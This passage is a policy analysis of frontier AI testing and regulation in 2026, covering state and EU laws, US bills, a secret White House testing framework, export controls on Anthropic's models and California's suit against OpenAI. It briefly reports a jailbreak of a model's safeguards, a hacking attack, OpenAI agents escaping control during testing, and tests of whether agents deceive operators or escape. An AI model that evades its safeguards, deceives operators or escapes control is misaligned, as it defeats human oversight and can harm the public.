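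| Law | Status in December 2026 | Government testing | Outside assessment | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Not required, but large developers disclose how far outsiders took part | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | Not required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
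| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The Commission may test a model, but need not do so before release | Signatories to the Code of Practice normally use external evaluators | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

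*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. A lab can skip testing by both AISI and CAISI without breaking the law. But a large developer that used no outside evaluator would have to disclose that, which partly addresses the problem of labs secretly refusing tests.

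The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and reduced the fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws define catastrophic risk in terms of harm from a single incident. Damage that builds up across many small incidents may therefore fall outside them.

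Illinois went a step further in July 2026. Its new law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor can check whether a company has met its obligations without testing what its next model can do.

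The EU AI Act comes closer to a testing mandate. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and attack them to find weaknesses. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Developers run the tests themselves, but since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains. A developer that refuses access for such an evaluation risks a fine.

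Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits signatories to using independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

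xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It remained bound by the Act and had to show its compliance in some other way. A lab that leaves a British or American testing agreement has no comparable duty to fall back on.

The penalties also differ greatly. A company with worldwide turnover of €50 billion could face a European fine of up to €1.5 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a leading lab might consider a small price for several weeks' advantage over a rival.

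### The bills in Washington and the states

The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version doesn't include it. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

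Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill since 2025 that would create a direct federal testing mandate. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. After the summer's hacking incidents, the two senators pressed for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

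A milder House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July 2026. It proposed national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits, partly to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the yearly audits would have applied to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

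By early December, Congress had stronger proposals to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards.
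- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would rely on independent organisations for testing. It would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would also use independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures after 18 months.

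Sanders has made the most drastic proposals. One of his bills would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things, government approval of AI systems before release, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill*. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced another bill, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who violated either could go to prison for up to 20 years.

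These bills face serious political obstacles. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. But the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

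Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed. Trump could also veto any that pass.

### A statutory footing for AISI

Britain is further from a testing law. *Guardrails for growth* found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps, including no statutory power to obtain models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. Giving AISI a right of access would close only the first of these, and testers who found a serious danger would still be unable to stop the launch.

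The MPs also want a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would cover dangers that no test had anticipated. The government does not have to accept a select committee's recommendations, although eWeek has reported that it is considering statutory pre-deployment testing. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says it plans to compare the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the evidence it hears on safety testing and incident reporting.

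### Whether compulsion would make testing worse

Defenders of voluntary testing expect that a company forced to cooperate would give testers only what the law requires. Compulsion might also damage relationships between labs and testers, since labs might speak less freely if the findings could lead to a fine. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as already in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

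Supporters can reply that the legal minimum need not be low. A statute could list what testers need, such as a helpful-only version of the model, details of the safeguards and a fixed number of weeks for testing. Evaluators based inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could see more than the company would choose to send them. Hungary has suggested a similar arrangement for EU safety teams.

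Supporters and opponents of a mandate have different labs in mind. A mandate might make testing somewhat worse at a lab that already cooperates fully, but even grudging access is an improvement at a lab that would otherwise refuse. Which effect would be larger depends on how often labs refuse and how dangerous the models they withhold from testing are. Official secrecy makes both hard to estimate.

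Tests written into law could also go out of date quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow about twelvefold during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. Fixed thresholds have the same weakness, because a law that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations misses a dangerous model trained with fewer. Ziosi describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks.

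Under Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which does not yet have bill text, NIST would set the standards and update them as risks change, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Because the methods would not be fixed in law, this is a good answer to the worry that tests will become outdated, provided that NIST keeps up. It would also give officials more discretion, which opponents of licensing already distrust.

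The shortage of testing capacity is a harder objection to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal proposal for depending on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Developing these would take years, and if Congress overrode state laws immediately, the country could have neither state rules nor working federal tests in the meantime. CAISI's small budget adds to the problem, because an understaffed compulsory scheme would either delay finished models or pass them after a superficial check.

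Legislators could reduce the load by covering only a handful of developers and dividing the work. An aide to Cantwell's committee told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups might be able to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Private testers have a conflict of interest if the lab chooses and pays them. The three newer bills would keep state laws in force while the federal system grows, which would remove much of the danger of a gap.

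More staff would not solve Britain's jurisdiction problem. *Guardrails for growth* acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models. Parliament could require a test before a company offers a model to British users, but the company might then delay or cancel its British launch. If a foreign developer published a model's weights, people in Britain could download them whether or not AISI had tested the model.

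## The case that secret voluntary testing gives officials unchecked power

Supporters of a testing law fear that labs will refuse to take part in voluntary testing. Other critics fear that the officials who ask for a model can force a lab to provide it, because they can hurt the company in other ways. Ball made a similar complaint in June about an involuntary approval regime. These critics would accept voluntary testing if the government published its rules, so that outsiders could check what officials were asking for and why.

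Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, has taken the argument to court. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it agrees that frontier models "should be rigorously tested for safety and security". But it objects that the White House has not explained how it tests models or how it decides which customers may have them first.

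### Requests from officials with other powers

Suppose a White House official calls a lab two weeks before a launch and asks that the government get the model first and approve the early customers. No law obliges the lab to agree, but the same government buys AI services, controls exports and can label a supplier a security risk. Even if the official mentions none of this, the lab's managers will remember that the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. They will also remember that export restrictions took two Anthropic models off the market in June.

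A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, warned that taking part in the framework "may prove closer to de facto mandatory in practice" because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. This is a forecast and does not show that officials have punished a lab for declining a test.

OpenAI's conduct in late June shows how hard it is to tell pressure from cooperation. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the company limited its new models to government-vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI may have shared the officials' worries about hacking. It may also have been reacting to what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The public facts, including Altman's praise for the process, fit both explanations.

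Published rules would make some abuses visible, though they would not remove the pressure. If the rules gave officials 30 days with a model and officials demanded 60, the lab could point to the difference. If officials approved one bank as an early customer and rejected a similar one, the rejected bank could ask which criterion it had failed. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), without such rules Congress cannot oversee the programme because it has not seen the terms, courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, excluded companies cannot find out why they were excluded, and the public cannot tell whether a decision was made for security or as a favour.

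Mike Masnick, who writes the technology policy blog Techdirt, suspects that the secrecy hides favours to industry. In *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad*, Masnick (2026) suggests that the White House may be hiding the framework because it would reveal "who the administration agreed to let write the rules". He cites *New York Times* reporting that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, which might lock in the two start-ups' lead. The executives responded by privately making the case for open-source models.

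The framework did exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to people who described it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The lobbying executives would have wanted this, but officials could have had other reasons, such as Trump's stated fear of losing the American lead in AI. Masnick presents his explanation as a guess and offers incompetence as another. The White House could rebut both explanations by publishing the document.

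### The record from June to November 2026

The first restriction was on CAISI's reports. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed EO 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. According to Gizmodo, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. CAISI had published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as recently as 1 May.

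Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in his 26 June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, *CAISI Letter* (2026). He supported the NSA's new role in testing, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November.

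The secrecy extended to the framework itself on 4 August, when officials previewed it for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Even they may not have learned much, because the framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but, according to people briefed on it who spoke to Axios, does not clearly define either. In September Axios added that the final text had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

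Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who usually want less regulation. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark, but told the conservative Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed his own request for the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

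Protect Democracy had asked for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to federal records unless an exemption applies. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September the group sued ONCD and three other agencies in federal court in Washington. Two weeks later it narrowed its request to four subjects:

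- the text of the framework
- the identity of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the programme
- the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearing house for software vulnerabilities that grew out of the same executive order.

ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and it withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that ONCD supplied:

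| What ONCD withheld | Pages | Grounds it gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

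The dates in this index are the critics' best evidence. From 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were telling labs which partners could have a model before its release, so they were controlling access before they had finished the rules for it. ONCD also wrote that the names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that labs proposed the partners and officials approved them. Approving partners would be a narrower power than choosing them, but an official who can strike names from a list still has a good deal of power over access.

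ONCD cited only the draft order, written nine days before Trump signed the final one, as the programme's legal authority. This gives some support to Protect Democracy's complaint that no statute authorises the framework. The complaint matters a great deal if labs are not free to decline, but less if they are, because the government needs little legal authority to make a request.

ONCD's national security claim is also hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In August a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But the FOIA exemption for national security covers only properly classified information. Either the official was wrong in August, or somebody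 classified the framework afterwards, or ONCD's claim is weak. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

Meanwhile, the White House was trying to supervise the testers more directly. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. The request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office became public on 8 November, when two former government officials described it anonymously to the Associated Press.

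The centre was poorly placed to resist pressure from the White House. Chris Fall's predecessor had lasted only days, and after Fall resigned, the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Nobody has produced evidence of an altered finding, but the centre no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders would be unlikely to spot one.

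### Liu's objection to the NSA's two roles

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that EO 14409 lets the NSA director both help set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. Her criticism would apply even if every official acted in good faith. If the benchmark measures the wrong skills, the people best placed to notice are the ones who designed it, and nobody outside has the access and expertise to correct them.

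The order spreads the work of building the benchmark across several agencies, including the Treasury and CISA. But the NSA director has the final say, so the agency's independence matters. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025 could weaken the agency's ability to coordinate the testing.

Liu would keep the benchmark classified and add an outside check. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assessed. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they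 authorise cloud services for government use. Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but expects the burden to be manageable because the centres already work for the department.

She also proposes that NIST consult the directors of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The criteria might cover companies that operate power grids or maintain software that hospitals rely on. Applicants could then see whether they qualified, and those rejected would have a basis for contesting the decision.

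The assessors would protect better against mistakes than against political pressure. They would be independent of the labs, but the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department. An assessor could report that a test measures hacking ability badly, but would find it harder to object that officials had used a sound test to delay a company they disliked. If its report were classified, the public would never read it. Published criteria deal with favouritism more directly, because anyone can compare them with the results, but they would work only if the government also gave reasons to the organisations it turned down.

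### How much secrecy security can justify

According to Mitchell, the administration's defenders say it is withholding the framework for national security and because the document is still changing. Officials have not explained the security risk in detail. Their most likely argument is that publishing the thresholds and tests would help attackers. A hostile government could learn which hacking skills the NSA considers dangerous and which it has overlooked. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold, or to do well on the known test questions without making it safer.

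This is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, and AISI keeps its detailed methods confidential for similar reasons. But Protect Democracy is seeking what it calls the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", and its complaint expressly excludes the benchmark and the threshold. An attacker would gain little from knowing how many days the government keeps a model, who makes the decision, or whether a lab can appeal.

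There are stronger reasons to withhold the names of the trusted partners, at least until general release. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking model would show criminals whose accounts to steal, and it might reveal a lab's customers to its rivals. Neither reason applies to the selection criteria or the number of partners. The 2015 law that ONCD cites protects information that companies share about cyber threats, so it seems a better fit for customer lists than for a framework that officials wrote.

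The risk of publishing test results justifies delay more than permanent secrecy. If testers find a way past a model's safeguards, publishing it would be reckless before the developer has fixed the problem, but less dangerous afterward. OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, including an explanation of why the safeguards had failed. Protect Democracy cites these reports as evidence that safety research depends on disclosure, since outside evaluators cannot otherwise know whether the government tests for the same failure. Secrecy is even harder to justify on these grounds for CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, because they concerned models that anyone could already use.

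That the framework is still changing is a weak reason to keep it secret. Agencies can publish a document and then revise it, and companies have a greater need to see rules that may change between launches. A columnist at Semafor offered a kinder explanation, that the government has not yet built much of a testing system to hide. The framework is seven pages long, which fits that explanation. If so, the secrecy would be less sinister, but officials would be exercising their discretion with very few written limits.

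### Where the three positions part

Supporters of voluntary testing, supporters of mandatory testing and critics of secrecy differ in how much they trust companies and officials. They also rely on different answers to four factual questions, which evidence can at least partly settle.

- **How much leverage do governments have without a testing law?** If officials can already make refusal very costly, a mandate would add less than its supporters expect, and limits on official power become more urgent. If labs can refuse cheaply, the critics of secrecy have overstated the danger and the case for a mandate is stronger.
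- **Why do labs take part or leave?** Voluntary testing is sturdier if labs value the testers' expertise for its own sake. It is fragile if they mainly want to please officials or avoid regulation, because either motive can disappear with a change of government.
- **What have voluntary codes achieved in other industries?** AI testing agreements are only a few years old, so older codes offer a longer record of whether companies keep promises that cost them money.
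- **Does testing get much worse when time is short?** If a few days are enough to find the serious flaws, a lab that delays access does little harm. If testers need weeks, even a law that requires access would achieve little unless it also fixed a minimum period.

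## What pressure governments can apply without a testing law

Governments can discourage refusal or reward participation without a law that requires testing. The United States can use export controls, government contracts, emergency production powers, lawsuits, the threat of legislation, and benefits that officials can grant or withhold. None of these gives officials a clear right to examine a model before release, but they can put at risk something else a lab wants, such as its foreign customers.

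In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls and contract exclusions against Anthropic and threatened to invoke emergency powers, while California sued OpenAI. These cases show how much such measures can harm a company, although none began with a lab refusing a test.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences for exports that could endanger national security. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now need a licence. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS can send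 a letter without their formal agreement.

If a lab refused a test, the Commerce Department could require an export licence for the untested model and withhold it until officials had examined the model. If the lab kept refusing, it could not lawfully offer the model to foreigners. American export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the lab's own foreign engineers might have to stop working on the model.

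### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI and several private organisations had helped it attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had also told the government about the release date several times without hearing an objection.

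Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, two days after the launch. Its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, considered the result a national security threat. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

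The written export order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

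Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said the technique was essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated and could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access.

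Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

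The order applied equally to allies and adversaries. Britain asked for an exemption and was refused, even though AISI had helped test Fable before its launch.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

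By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government broader early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff to work alongside the testers. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier that said it did not require such approval.

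The government had shown that it could halt a release within a day, without a testing law or an interagency review. Anthropic's cooperation before launch didn't protect it. The company had given testers access and nobody accused it of breaking a promise, so the government was not enforcing a testing agreement. The pressure may have gotten the government better access afterwards, but Anthropic described its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how much the company conceded.

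The administration linked export controls to testing more directly after the episode. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in EO 14409. His answer amounts to a warning to labs that skip a voluntary process. One person familiar with the June order had already described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

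### Whether the June order was lawful

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two grounds that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if the risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable.

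Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Anthropic's customers also used the models remotely, without receiving a copy, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. A rule about particular foreign intelligence services was also a weak basis for restricting all foreigners.

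Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether the department had measured other companies' models against the same standard.

No court answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short order can therefore do a great deal of commercial harm and end before a judge reviews it, which makes such orders more useful to officials and more worrying to critics of unchecked power.

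Export controls would put little pressure on a lab that used a model only internally, with American staff, and a lab that could verify its customers' nationality might keep its American ones. Using the controls repeatedly would also have drawbacks for the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) cites reports that the June suspension renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology.

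### Government contracts

Agencies choose their own suppliers, so they could make early access for testers a condition of buying a lab's products. The Pentagon can go further and exclude a company as a supply chain risk under either Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces or the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

The Pentagon used both against Anthropic in 2026. The dispute was about military uses of Claude, not pre-deployment testing, but it is the best evidence of what contract pressure can achieve. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

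On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give way. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with different results. On 27 August a federal judge in the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and violated Section 3252. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black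 box" model, according to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under FASCSA (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision put companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

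For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own systems but cannot order its contractors to boycott the company. Even before the August ruling, the Justice Department had accepted that contractors could use Claude for commercial work and for work for other federal agencies, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

The contract Anthropic lost was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. That was less than 1% of the company's annualised revenue, which the Congressional Research Service put at $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. Some defence contractors reportedly stopped using Claude after Hegseth's announcement, but Claude was the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after it.

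The government also wanted the product it was banning. The Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban and told Anthropic "we are very close here", and by August officials were discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work. A government can enforce a ban more easily when it has good alternatives, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems.

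Refusing to buy from labs that avoid testing would probably be lawful, since the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier. But losing government contracts would put little pressure on a lab with billions of dollars in private revenue. Turning other customers against the lab would hurt it much more, but that part of Hegseth's campaign failed in court. The ruling also depended heavily on Anthropic's public criticism of the government, so a lab that quietly skipped a test would have a weaker retaliation claim than one that explained its refusal in the press.

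### Emergency production powers

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Three days later he declared the company a security risk instead. The district court cited the contradiction as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, which helped Anthropic win its case.

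Officials could try the same approach with a lab that refused a test, by ordering early access as if placing a defence order. The legal obstacle is the one Ball and Frazier identified, a poor fit with the act. Biden's rules covered AI developers in general, so they are a weak precedent for seizing access to one company's unreleased model. A lab would almost certainly challenge the order in court, and the case could outlast the few weeks in which a pre-release test is useful.

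### Lawsuits and liability

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

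OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company on 30 September. A prosecutor investigating possible violations can demand documents, a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has under its agreements.

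OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

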